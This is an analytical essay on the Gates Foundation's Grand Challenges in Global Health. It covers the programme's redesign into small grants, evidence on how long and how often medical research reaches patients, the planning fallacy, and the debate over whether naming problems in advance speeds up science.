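Four years after Gates admitted he had been naive about heat-stable vaccines, the foundation was again finding out whether a device could work before it knew whether clinics needed it. This order can be reasonable, because the price of a machine is hard to estimate without a prototype, and the prototypes cost far less than full development would have. But researchers could have first studied how many patients a correct diagnosis would help, since that does not depend on the machine.

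### Smaller grants and different questions

By 2007 Gates had decided against another round of multimillion-dollar grants. Grand Challenges Explorations, which began the next year, gave $100,000 for a first test of an idea. Applicants wrote two pages, needed no preliminary data, and heard back about three months after the deadline, according to Nanowerk (2008). Teams with promising first results could compete for larger follow-on grants.

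The foundation funded only about 3 percent of the ideas, almost exactly the same share as in the original programme, although Gates joked in 2010 that "you get a hundred grand if you even pretend you can cure AIDS." A mistake now cost far less, because one average grant from 2005 would pay for a hundred of the new ones. Gates knew that $100,000 would not buy a breakthrough, but he thought it would let scientists add a new goal to work that someone else was already funding, and that it would buy a lot in a developing country.

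Peter Singer, whose Toronto group had advised the first grantees, set out the lessons in a 2014 article for Grand Challenges Canada. He thought it had been unwise to offer up to $20 million for every kind of problem. He wanted funders to start with $100,000 for a proof of concept and release more as projects met clear milestones. He also wanted them to look harder for innovators in developing countries, who know what people can afford and how goods reach them, and to combine science with social and business innovation. About half of the original challenges had been about vaccines, but he preferred calls for proposals that started from the people meant to benefit, such as newborns or girls.

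By 2014 most of the foundation's new grants had milestones built in, and more of them went to developing countries, HeraldNet reported. Some of its calls for proposals did not involve new technology. In one, the foundation sought better ways to get existing drugs to people with parasitic infections, and in another, ways to empower women and girls. The foundation wrote in 2016 that it now gave smaller grants for a wider range of ideas and thought more about how research would come to save lives.

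Small grants and stage gates address only part of what had gone wrong with the vaccines. They limit the loss when an idea doesn't work, but Sievers's idea worked. He would have easily passed a $100,000 test, and probably most of the technical gates after it. The foundation would have stopped or redirected his project early only if one of the gates had required him to show who would make the vaccine and which clinics would buy it. A two-page application has little room for that. Singer's second and third lessons come closer to addressing this problem.

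The Canadian government adopted the model first. It proposed a version in 2008 and launched Grand Challenges Canada in 2010, with small first grants under the name Stars in Global Health. The American aid agency USAID followed with calls for proposals on health, farming, energy and education, and Norway, Sweden and Britain joined some of the schemes. India and Brazil set up their own, and Israel, South Africa and Peru had started theirs by late 2014. Singer called this spread the "one great surprise" of the programme. The spread shows that funders liked the model, but they adopted it before anyone could know whether it saved lives at a reasonable cost.

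### Did the redesign work?

The small Explorations grants did not produce quick results. According to HeraldNet, none of the projects had borne fruit by the end of 2014, six years after the program began. But six years is too short to judge them, given how long the dengue project took.

The toilets are a more worrying example, because they suggest that the foundation repeated its mistake with the vaccines. It had called for toilets that turn waste into energy or other useful products. In 2013 several went into service in Raichur, a city in southern India, at about $8,000 each, and the residents refused to use them. Jason Kass, the founder of a company that sells simple composting toilets, argued that many of the designs, with their solar panels and combustion chambers, were too complicated ever to be practical. He had a competing product, but the refusal in Raichur supports him. Doulaye Kone,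 who worked on the toilets at the foundation, answered that mass production would lower the price and that private companies would install and service them for a small fee. This was at least a plan for adoption, although it came after the prototypes.

Buchsbaum offered more favourable evidence from the foundation's survey of applicants it had turned down. Of these, 43 percent said they had come up with their idea in response to the call, and another 8 percent had found money for their idea elsewhere. He took this as a sign that a call stimulates research beyond the projects it funds. The effect looks small, since few of the rejected applicants reported finding money, and some of those who did might have found it anyway.

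Varmus's 2014 question, whether the programme had been a success, was therefore still open for both the old and the new grants. The critical evaluation he wanted was harder to carry out because the board had not agreed at the start how to measure success. The foundation's own 2016 retrospective covered only 14 of the first 44 projects and none of the Explorations grants.

Explorations would be easier to evaluate than the first 44 grants. It drew thousands of applications, so an outside researcher could compare the ideas that narrowly won money with those that narrowly missed it, and see which had led to something in use ten years later. The foundation could evidently reach the rejected applicants, because it had already surveyed them. Such a study would also show how much the grants added to what scientists would have done without them.

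The foundation still runs the scheme through open calls, regularly issuing new challenges and funding the proposals it finds most promising (Gates Foundation, *All Awards*). Its database lists 2,542 awards since 2005 (Gates Foundation), so the original 44 make up less than 2 percent of the total.

The clearest attempt to correct the original question took place under another name between 2018 and 2020, when the Gates Foundation, Gavi, WHO, UNICEF and PATH compared 24 possible improvements to vaccines. They started from the delivery problems that countries had reported, and judged each idea on cost and feasibility as well as its effect on health. They chose three: heat stability, skin patches and barcodes on packaging. The first two address problems that the founders of Grand Challenges had picked almost twenty years earlier, and that still mattered to health services. But it was only in 2023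 and 2024 that the partners asked 33 countries how much heat stability they needed, and what they would give up to get it.

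## How long should the founders have expected it to take?

When Gates announced the programme in 2003, others had already measured how often promising laboratory findings become treatments and how long that takes. The figures available to the founders gave some support to Gates's guess about the number of successes, but almost none to his hope of saving lives within five years.

### What a founder could have looked up in 2003

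The most relevant study came out in April 2003, between the announcement in Davos and the list of fourteen challenges. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading science journals. They found 101 articles whose authors clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention, then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002. The last column of the table below applies the shares they found to 44 projects.

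| What had happened after about 20 years | Findings (of 101) | Equivalent for 44 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had published a randomised trial | 27 | 12 |
| At least one trial had a favourable result | 19 | 8 |
| Regulators had licensed a product | 5 | 2 |
| Doctors used the product widely | 1 | 0.4 |

Waiting longer would not have helped most of the others. If nobody had published a human study within 10 to 12 years, a later one was unlikely.

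The founders could have objected that nobody had taken charge of those 101 findings, whereas their own projects would have money and milestones. The study offers some support for this. When one of an article's authors worked for a company, the finding moved into human trials about eight times as fast (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 19). But companies may have joined the work that was closest to being useful. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis (2004) took the result as a sign that companies mostly develop ideas they have worked on from the start and seldom pick up those of independent scientists. Most Grand Challenges grants went to universities, so if he was right, many of the projects would struggle to find a manufacturer.

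Ioannidis also suggested that many of the original promises were premature, because scientists in the 1980s studied one or two biological pathways in diseases that involve hundreds of genes. This explanation applies less to infections, whose causes are better known, although Young's tuberculosis team also started with an oversimplified picture of the disease.

Historians of drug development had also found long delays. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) lists a 1996 study in which Cockburn and Henderson traced drugs back to the research that made them possible. The drugs took an average of 28 years to reach the market after that research, with a range of 11 to 67 years.

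*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1996 forecast that 22 percent of vaccine projects would reach the market after ten years of development. That forecast makes Gates's hit rate of 10 to 20 percent look reasonable for projects that already had a candidate vaccine, but it rules out his date. Even a vaccine ready for animal tests when the grants began in 2005 would have been due in about 2015, and most teams had years of laboratory work to do first.

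A new form of an existing vaccine might be quicker to develop, since its makers already know the active ingredient works. Sievers's measles powder was one of these, but he had no results in people until late 2013.

### What later studies added

In a 2008 paper in *Science*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and other colleagues worked backward from 32 treatments. Each was the subject of a study from 1990 to 2004 that claimed a benefit and had at least 1,000 citations, according to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog. For each treatment, they looked up when someone first described or patented the substance. The median gap between that date and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 14 to 44 years, as quoted in Respectful Insolence's *The life cycle of translational research* (2008).

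The 24 years may be too high for treatments that work. Some of the 32 were old substances, such as vitamin E, for which researchers in the 1990s claimed large benefits that later studies contradicted. The median was 44 years for contradicted treatments and 17 for the rest.

The 17-year figure may also be too low. The researchers could include only treatments that had become famous by 2004, so an idea from 1980 that needed forty years was not in the sample. They also measured only up to a well-known publication, which may come long before most patients get the treatment. The ethics blogger pointed out that counting citations favours common, high-profile diseases and misses successes such as bone marrow transplants. It probably also misses many treatments for diseases of the poor, which fewer scientists write about.

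Morris and colleagues tried to find out why the figure of 17 years comes up often in this field. They reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. One team got 17 years by measuring the time from original research to use in practice, and another got it by tracing papers on the care of newborns back through four generations of citations. A third author gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to sale.

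Morris and colleagues suspected that the three estimates agreed partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, so researchers tend to miss the longest delays. The first estimate was also a sum of averages from separate studies of different stages. When they took account of the wide range in just one of those stages, the total rose from 17 years to as much as 23 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed an idea all the way into practice.

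*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) did follow ideas that far, in seven case studies of heart disease and mental health. It measured the time from when somebody had a definite treatment to test until Britain made a concerted national effort to introduce it. Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, took 23 years, olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia, took 20, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49.

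Amlodipine went from discovery to its first large trial in six years. Researchers then took another 17 years to complete trials, review the evidence and write national guidance. Some of this delay matters less than it seems, because doctors can prescribe a drug before a guideline recommends it. Still, the pattern is similar to that of the dengue project, where most of the years came after the central discovery.

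### How long each stage takes

Drug companies keep records of how long each stage of development lasts and how many products pass it. In *Funding global health product R&D* (2018), Terry, Yamey and colleagues used records of more than 25,000 products, along with published studies and interviews, to build a planning tool for funders of research on neglected diseases. They estimated how long animal tests and each of the three usual phases of human trials last, and how likely a product is to pass each stage. Adding the durations and multiplying the chances gives the first four rows of the table. The last row, which includes approval, comes from Pronker and colleagues, who studied 605 vaccine candidates in development between 1998 and 2009.

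| Product | Years | Chance of success | Successes from 44 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine made by a known method | 9.5 | 9.1% | 4.0 |
| Vaccine that needs a completely new approach | 12.5 | 2.8% | 1.2 |
| Drug that works in a known way | 10.9 | 10.4% | 4.6 |
| Drug that works in a new way, for a poorly understood disease | 11.1 | 2.5% | 1.1 |
| Average vaccine | 10.7 | 6% | 2.6 |

The second row is the best guide to the many Grand Challenges vaccines that needed a new approach. Its hit rate is about 3 percent, far below the foundation's 20 percent. Even that is generous, because Terry and colleagues left out early laboratory research, approval and the building of factories. A five-year grant for laboratory work, 12.5 years of tests and about a year for approval add up to nearly 19 years.

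Development times also vary widely around the average, depending on the disease. Pronker and colleagues found that HIV vaccines needed 17 years just to get through trials, and none had gone on to seek approval. Vaccines against pandemic influenza took 8.5 years, including approval. The founders could not have known these numbers in 2003, but it was already clear that HIV was a harder target than flu.

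Vieira, Kimmitt and Moon (2021), in *Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D*, compared charities and companies on drugs for neglected diseases and found that the stages took about equally long. Commercial records therefore seem a fair guide to durations, even though a charity might be faster because it does not have to make a profit, or slower because it has less experience. The researchers contacted 48 organisations and received some kind of data from 13, which was too little to compare failure rates.

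The planning tool would have been less useful for Yager's hand-held laboratory. Terry and colleagues assume 4.5 years and a 75 percent chance of success for a diagnostic device that improves on existing technology. They had little published data on diagnostics and relied on experts' opinions. Yager wanted something much more ambitious than an improvement, and after five years he had no finished device.

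Covid-19 vaccines are the obvious exception to these figures. Regulators authorised the first ones within a year of the publication of the virus's genome. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, a paper on why moving from research to use might take 17 months instead of 17 years, attributes the speed to an extreme crisis. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages that they would normally run in sequence. Scientists had also been working on the underlying methods for decades. Counted from the start of that work, Covid-19 vaccines took about as long as other new medicines. The Grand Challenges teams had no such emergency, and most had no tested method to start from.

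### Why experienced people forecast too early

Varmus and his board had spent their careers in medical research and must have known that it is slow, but people often fail to use such knowledge when they make forecasts. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency, that scientists and writers regularly underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many earlier deadlines. They called this the planning fallacy.

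In their account, the mistake comes from taking an "internal approach", which means thinking through the steps of the plan and how long each should take. The planner leaves out most of the things that could go wrong because each is unlikely, but many small risks add up. If a project has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do so is 35 percent. Adding extra time seldom corrects the error, because people stay too close to their first guess.

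Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. The students expected, on average, to hand in their work in 33.9 days. Those who finished took an average of 55.5 days, and four had still not finished two terms later. Only 30 percent met their own forecast. The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

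Students who expected to take longer than others usually did, so the forecasts were useful for predicting the order in which students would finish, though not the dates. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues eliminated the bias by telling people to connect their past experience with the new forecast. Remembering past delays was often not enough, because people blamed them on special circumstances that they did not expect to recur.

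The design of Grand Challenges encouraged an internal approach. The board would accept a problem only if somebody could describe a critical path to its solution, so every applicant had to tell a story in which each step led to the next. As far as the summary of the August 2003 meeting shows, the board discussed how difficult each challenge was and its likely impact, but not how long similar work had taken. Competition may have made matters worse, because with more than 1,500 letters for 44 grants, a scientist who honestly asked for twenty years would have had little chance against one who promised results in five.

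Some planners give optimistic dates on purpose to get a project approved. Applicants had a reason to do this, but Gates was spending his own foundation's money and had nobody to persuade, so his error looks more like an honest mistake.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was an "external approach", in which the forecaster asks how long such projects usually last. The forecaster chooses a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past projects, and finds out how long they took. Only then does the forecaster consider what is special about the new one, and adjust the average accordingly:

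forecast = class average + *r* × (own guess − class average)

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well such guesses have predicted results in the past. If they have been useless, *r* is 0 and the forecast is the average.

Suppose that Gates guesses five years and that *r* is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. With Cockburn and Henderson's average of 28 years for drugs, the forecast is 28 + 0.3 × (5 − 28), or about 21 years. With the ten years that vaccine developers expected in 1996, it is 8.5 years, not counting the laboratory work that comes first. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and there is no formula for choosing one, but both classes give forecasts longer than five years.

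The method had moved beyond psychology by 2003, when Kahneman and Lovallo published a version for managers, according to *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article for project managers. The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later simplified it by comparing past projects' costs with their planners' predictions. A funder can do the same with time, but needs a record of how long past projects were supposed to take, and in 2003 the founders of Grand Challenges had no earlier rounds to learn from.

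A good objection to using the method here is that nobody can look up how long it takes to make a discovery that no one has made before. Kahneman and Tversky themselves thought that some forecasts have almost no reference class, and one of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Predicting when there will be an HIV vaccine is the same kind of problem.

But this is true only of discovery. The trials, approval and manufacture that follow are similar from one vaccine to the next, and figures for how long they take already existed. The founders could have left the time for discovery open and added ten years for the rest. This would have given them only a minimum, not a forecast, but it would have shown that 2010 was too early.

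### An empty record after ten years

A programme that eventually has a good success rate can still have no successes after ten years. The illustrative example below assumes that all 44 projects start together and go through five stages, and that each project either passes or drops out at the end of each stage.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success | Year in which it ends | Projects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
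| Proof of concept | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 22 |
| Product development and animal tests | 4 | 0.6 | 9 | 13 |
| Early trials | 4 | 0.7 | 13 | 9 |
| Large trials | 3 | 0.9 | 16 | 8 |
| Approval, manufacture and first use | 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 7 |

The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 15 percent, which is above the 10 percent that Gates said would justify the programme. At that rate, seven products would be in use after 20 years. At year ten, none would be in use and thirteen projects would have just begun early trials. A reporter who asked then how many lives the projects had saved would get the same answer that Doughton got in 2014.

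A programme in which every project was going to fail would also have no products at year ten, so we can't use the lack of products to tell whether a programme will succeed. The number of projects still moving forward is more informative. In the example, 13 projects have passed the second stage by year nine. The foundation counted nine on a path towards development at about the same point. With the odds in the example, a programme would have nine or fewer projects left about one time in nine, so the foundation's count was disappointing but could have been bad luck.

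By year 21 the excuse is much weaker. In the example, seven products would be in use by then, but the programme has only one known product in use. If each project really had a 15 percent chance of success and took 20 years, the probability of one success or none would be less than 1 percent. Leaving out the thirteen grants for new vaccines, many of which were meant to produce knowledge, raises that probability to about 4 percent. Keeping all 44 projects but assuming that half of the eventual successes need more than 20 years raises it to about 14 percent.

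The odds for vaccines that need a completely new approach fit the record better. If each of the 44 projects had a 2.8 percent chance of success, the probability of at most one success would be about 65 percent. Not all the projects were vaccines, and some may have succeeded without anyone reporting it. Even so, the slow pace of medical research explains the lack of successes by 2014 much better than it explains the record in 2026. The foundation probably overestimated how many projects would succeed, as well as how quickly.

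### Would a better forecast have helped?

Rob Horsch, whose department at the Gates Foundation took over the banana project's funding, told the foundation, "We've already put in 10 years and we're years away from a product." If the foundation had known how long the project would take, he added, "I'm not sure we would have done it."

James Dale had underestimated the cost too. He first asked for about $1.1 million over four years. The programme eventually paid about $6 million, and Horsch's department added $4.5 million after that grant ran out in 2012.

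A longer wait does make research less valuable. In Morris and colleagues' example of heart disease research in Britain, the health gains alone gave a return of 13 percent a year if treatments arrived after 10 years, but only 6 percent if they took 25. With an honest forecast, the banana project might therefore have lost its grant to quicker projects, even if it was still worth funding.

The economist Albert Hirschman had argued in 1967 that mistakes like this can be useful. He had studied eleven development projects that the World Bank helped to finance. One of them, a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, lost its main raw material when the local bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for other crops to replace it, and the mill ended up with a more varied supply. If the planners had foreseen the trouble, they might never have built the mill.

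Hirschman thought that people underestimate the difficulties of a project and also their own ability to solve them. Since they cannot count on ideas they have not had yet, they would turn down many good projects if they saw the difficulties clearly. Underestimating the difficulties cancels out underestimating their ability, and by the time trouble comes they have invested too much to give up. He called this the "hiding hand", after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

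The banana project partly fits this story. When a soybean gene failed to raise the iron content, Dale's team turned to a rice gene that another Australian scientist had worked on. By 2015, seven Ugandans had earned doctorates or were about to, and Dale expected their laboratory to manage the next such project without him. But these are side benefits, and nobody has confirmed that farmers have the banana.

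Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea in 2016 on a much larger sample of about 2,000 projects, such as dams, railways and roads. If he was right, projects that cost more than expected should usually make up for it with larger benefits than expected. They found this in only about one project in five. More often the planners had been too optimistic about both, and costs were higher and benefits lower than they had promised.

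Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test is strong evidence against the hiding hand as a general rule, since Hirschman had only eleven cases. It is weaker evidence about research, because a railway rarely brings ten times its expected benefits, while the benefits of a single vaccine can outweigh the costs of dozens of failures. They also compared results with forecasts, and a project can fall short of its forecast and still be better than nothing.

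Gates's behaviour is another reason to doubt that the programme needed a mistaken timetable to win funding. He expected most of the projects to fail and paid for them anyway, so he might also have accepted a twenty-year wait.

But he would have had to budget for it. In the five-stage example, the first five years take 220 project-years (44 projects for five years each), and carrying the survivors to the end takes another 202. Even if a year of trials cost no more than a year in the laboratory, the programme would have needed nearly twice the money or had to start with about 23 projects instead of 44. In practice, trials cost far more. Terry and colleagues put the final phase for one new kind of vaccine at about $133 million, close to a third of what the founders spent on all 44 projects.

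## Does naming the problem in advance speed science up?

Critics of Grand Challenges in Global Health have made two complaints that people often confuse, though they lead to different advice. The first is that discoveries cannot be made on demand, so a funder who names the problem in advance will mostly waste money and should let scientists choose their own questions. The second is that the problems did not need a discovery, because poor countries lacked clinics, clean water and income more than they lacked inventions. On this view, funders should pay for nurses and water pipes.

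### The War on Cancer

The usual warning against naming a target is the American campaign to cure cancer. In December 1969 a group founded by the campaigner Mary Lasker ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. Little more than a year later, President Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Many leading scientists opposed the plan, fearing it would divert attention from other research, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (Emanuel, 2021) puts the investment at more than $1.6 billion, or about $10 billion in 2021 money.

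It is unclear whether anyone in charge set a date. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021) says Nixon himself promised a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. But the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler told Emanuel only that some people thought a cure might come that soon, and a doctor told the documentary makers at Retro Report much the same. As with Gates's hopes for 2010, the disappointment is better documented than the forecast. By 1975 the American Cancer Society was answering charges that the campaign was wasteful, and by about 1978 people were calling it a "medical Vietnam".

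The campaign produced important science, though much of it was not what the public had been waiting for. Frank Rauscher, who ran the National Cancer Institute from 1972 to 1976, thought one of its main legacies might be the identification of oncogenes, genes that can turn a cell cancerous. That work grew out of a programme on viruses and cancer that the institute began in the 1960s and expanded with the new money. Rauscher also listed benefits for other diseases, including AIDS, in a statement on the Cancer History Project's website. He was defending his own record, but his point about oncogenes is sound. Varmus, who chaired the Grand Challenges board, shared his Nobel Prize for showing where these genes come from, so he knew from his own career that a campaign could miss its target and still produce important science.

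Nixon's comparison was also poor, because nobody in 1971 understood cancer as well as scientists had understood the physics behind the atomic bomb and the moon landing when those projects began. Physicists had split the uranium atom before the government set out to build a bomb, and engineers already knew the laws of motion that would take a rocket to the moon.

### What the Pentagon learned from its weapons

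The best evidence in favour of naming the problem comes from the American military. In the 1960s the Defense Department wanted to know which of its research had been useful. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists studied 20 recent weapons and other major pieces of equipment, including missiles, a cargo plane and naval mines. The teams identified what was new in each compared with the model it replaced, and traced each new feature back to the people who had the idea and first showed that it could work. They documented 710 of these events.

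Of the 710 technological events, 61 percent aimed to meet a particular weapon's needs. More than 85 percent happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Results of basic research on an assigned problem went into a weapon about nine years after scientists had the idea. Some results of basic research without an assigned problem took 20 years or more.

Taken at face value, this means naming the problem can save a decade, but the investigators looked only at work done after 1945 and spent about three months on each weapon, so they missed older science that everyone by then took for granted. They admitted that people who wanted a better amplifier but knew no quantum physics would probably not have invented the transistor. They also started from weapons the military had built, which left out directed projects that failed. Officials are also more likely to assign a problem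 when the answer already looks close, which would make directed research look fast even if the assignment made no difference.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, sponsored a rival study called TRACES. Its researchers traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope, much further back, and classed about 70 percent of the key events as research with no mission in view. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, 70 percent of this undirected work was complete, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented work.

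Each sponsor got a result that suited it, but the two results are compatible. Undirected research tends to come before directed research, so the share of each that a historian finds depends on how far back they look. The dengue project followed this pattern. Before O'Neill had a plan that anyone could fund, biologists had studied Wolbachia for its own sake for years, and Benzer had described the popcorn strain while working on fruit flies.

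Some of Project Hindsight's less famous findings fit Grand Challenges even better. In at least three cases, the military began to develop a weapon after somebody had wrongly assured it that the necessary science already existed. About 41 percent of the events behind the Lance missile happened after its development had started. The investigators blamed engineers who extrapolated from experience, more boldly the more advanced the weapon was. Baker's belief that his laboratory could redesign an enzyme in six months looks like the same mistake.

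They also noticed that much important science came from people who were not recognised experts. In the cases they examined, a scientist had disagreed with colleagues about an approach, left the group and found money elsewhere. They concluded that every field needs several funders. In the four areas of science that the most weapons relied on, which included transistors and rocket engines, most of the research was not for any one weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the design engineers had. If that is what made the work useful, regular contact with users may matter more than a published list of problems. The heat-stable vaccine teams had the list, but the funders learned only later what clinics and manufacturers needed.

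### Where medical advances come from

President Johnson concluded from the Pentagon's research that medicine too should "zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, disagreed and published a reply in 1976. They asked scientists and doctors which articles had been essential to later advances in treating the heart and lungs. Of the articles selected, 41 percent described work that had no clinical aim at the time and 62 percent described basic research, according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010), by two campaigners against animal experiments. The second figure is higher because some basic research into how the body works, like Young's tuberculosis project, has a clinical aim.

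Comroe and Dripps greatly influenced governments, but their method was weak. According to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003), it was unclear whose opinions they asked for, how they judged the advances and what counted as a key article. A medical editor complained that they left out the discovery that smoking damages the heart and lungs, which he thought mattered more to most doctors in the field than any treatment.

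Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *Basic research and health*, tried a more objective method. They took five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, followed the citations back from one paper to the next, and classed only 2 to 21 percent of the underlying research as basic, far below 62 percent. But older work is harder to trace through citations, so the method probably misses the oldest and most basic research, and intensive care is a practical branch of medicine. According to Times Higher Education, the critics questioned whether anyone had measured how much basic research contributes to treatment, but did not dispute that it contributes.

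Surprises are common even when scientists choose their own questions. The National Science Foundation reviewed two decades of significant advances in fields such as mathematics, astronomy and chemistry, and traced only about half of them directly to an explicit research proposal. The rest came from an unexpected event or a general line of research. So if half of a directed programme's best results are not in its plan, that is not a special failing of directed programmes.

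None of these studies can settle the argument, because they all start from successes and count the earlier work that led to them. A funder needs to know what an extra million dollars would achieve with a named target and without one.

### The price of changing a scientist's subject

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, came closer to this question by studying how scientists respond when the NIH offers money for particular topics. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the estimate from an early version of his paper. A funder has to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a small change. These figures imply raising a grant from about $330,000 a year to about $1.3 million.

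Even with this drawback to targeted calls, the early version of Myers's paper found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), still puts the cost of switching high, but suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for that cost.

The Grand Challenges grants averaged about $10 million over five years, or $2 million a year. That is twice the extra sum in Myers's estimate, although each grant usually had to support several laboratories. But Myers's published version describes the necessary money as an expected amount, which accounts for the chance of getting nothing. With one grant for every 35 letters, someone deciding whether to apply could expect about $58,000 a year on average, far less than Myers's estimate.

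By that reasoning, the call should have appealed mainly to scientists whose work was already close to one of the fourteen challenges. The winners fit this description fairly well. O'Neill, Burt and Hill had all been working on their ideas before the call, and Sievers, though new to measles vaccines, was still making aerosols. For these scientists, the programme mostly paid for the next stage of an idea they already had.

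### Did the call bring new people in?

Bill Gates thinks naming the problems in advance did speed science up. He said in 2014 that few top scientists had been working on global health when the programme began, and that one of its goals had been to attract more of them. "Many, many smart minds are getting involved," he told the anniversary meeting, according to HeraldNet. He gave no figures, and global health was also attracting more money and attention from other sources in those years.

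The only numbers come from the foundation's survey of rejected applicants, 8 percent of whom found money elsewhere. Explorations turned down about 97 of every 100 ideas, so that 8 percent would be nearly eight more projects for every 100 ideas submitted. Of the applicants, 43 percent had formed their idea for the call. If new and old ideas were equally likely to find a funder, perhaps three of the eight projects would have come from ideas the call inspired. The call would then have produced about as much new research outside the foundation's budget as inside it.

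This is probably too generous. Buchsbaum does not say how many people the foundation surveyed or how many replied, and applicants who had since found money may have been keener to answer. Those who hoped to apply again had a reason to tell the foundation that its call had inspired them. A new idea can also stay within a scientist's existing field, as when a malaria researcher thinks of another malaria experiment. The survey also had no comparison group, and because scientists form new ideas all the time, some of the 43 percent would have thought of something equally good without the call.

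A call can also show the funder the state of a whole field. The foundation's 2009 call for diagnostic tools and a Canadian one the following year drew more than 1,000 submissions, including unpublished academic work and companies' private concepts. Buchsbaum says this overview shaped the foundation's later plans, though he calls the evidence for this sort of benefit mainly anecdotal.

### Surprises inside a directed programme

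Several of the programme's best results came from exploratory research, which its founders had excluded. O'Neill's team had not planned to find that Wolbachia blocks dengue virus. The gene-drive project sped up when other scientists developed CRISPR, and the tuberculosis project's main achievement was to show that its starting assumption was wrong. These cases strongly support the view that discoveries cannot be planned.

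But naming the problem had prepared researchers to use these unexpected discoveries. The grant had already given O'Neill's laboratory mosquitoes that carried the bacterium, so the team could test them against dengue and knew at once why the result mattered. CRISPR was available to every laboratory, and it helped Burt's group so much because the group had spent years learning how to alter mosquitoes.

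O'Neill believes no other funder would have trusted him with so much on so little proof. He is grateful for the grant and so not neutral, but his belief is consistent with his long search for money and Klausner's view of the NIH. The grant may well have saved him several years.

His case doesn't show whether naming the problem helped or only the money did. A rich foundation that backed risky biology without publishing a list of problems might also have funded him. The list probably helped, though, because a board looking for ways to disable disease-carrying insects was bound to take a plan to infect mosquitoes seriously, while a general panel of biologists might have thought it eccentric.

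The funders also helped by holding O'Neill to the problem while leaving him free to abandon the life-shortening strain he had first proposed. Naming a problem in advance seems to speed up the middle of the process, when somebody has a promising idea and needs money and a reason to persist with it. It does less to bring about the first insight sooner, and almost nothing to shorten the trials and approvals that took up most of the dengue project's time.

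### Did the problems need new science?

In a 2005 essay in *The Lancet*, Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a professor of public health at the University of Toronto, accused the programme of a "narrowly conceived understanding of health as the product of technical interventions" (quoted in Alliance magazine). She cited estimates that existing measures could prevent two-thirds of child deaths.

She went through the challenges one by one. She agreed that vaccines that need no refrigerator would help villages without electricity, but asked why not support electricity too, since it would also keep food fresh and let people study after dark. She feared that a good vaccine against diarrhoea would make clean water seem less urgent, even though clean water prevents many other illnesses. She thought that packing every nutrient into one staple crop would make people dangerously dependent on it, and cited the Irish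 potato famine.

Birn's main historical example was Uruguay. From 1905 its governments tried almost every known way of reducing infant deaths, but the rate hardly changed for nearly four decades. It began to fall steeply after the country introduced family allowances in 1943. This suggests that the allowances helped, but Uruguay is only one country, and antibiotics were becoming available in the same decade. Birn wrote that it was nearly impossible to separate the effects of medicine from those of social change in this period.

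McCoy objected to the opportunity cost of new inventions for a similar reason. He told HeraldNet that poor countries could reduce the toll of many diseases simply by strengthening their health systems.

The objection is not very convincing as a claim about money. Nobody seems to have shown that a government or donor spent less on clinics because of the programme. The foundation had put $1 billion into all its Grand Challenges by 2014, or about $100 million a year, and it spent more than $3 billion in 2014 alone. Its largest grantee was Gavi, which helps to buy existing vaccines. Cascade PBS (2009), a Seattle broadcaster, pointed out that articles in *The Lancet* had accused the foundation of doing both too much research and too much service delivery. McCoy may be right about attention, which is harder to measure.

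Gates defends the programme as a remedy for market failure. In 2014 he asked, "Why is there so much more research done on baldness than on malaria?" and answered that rich people go bald but don't die of malaria. He argues that companies will not pay for research that only the poor need, so philanthropists should. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) quotes him as saying that "a vast, unexplored space of innovation" with potentially fantastic returns lies beyond what business and government will fund.

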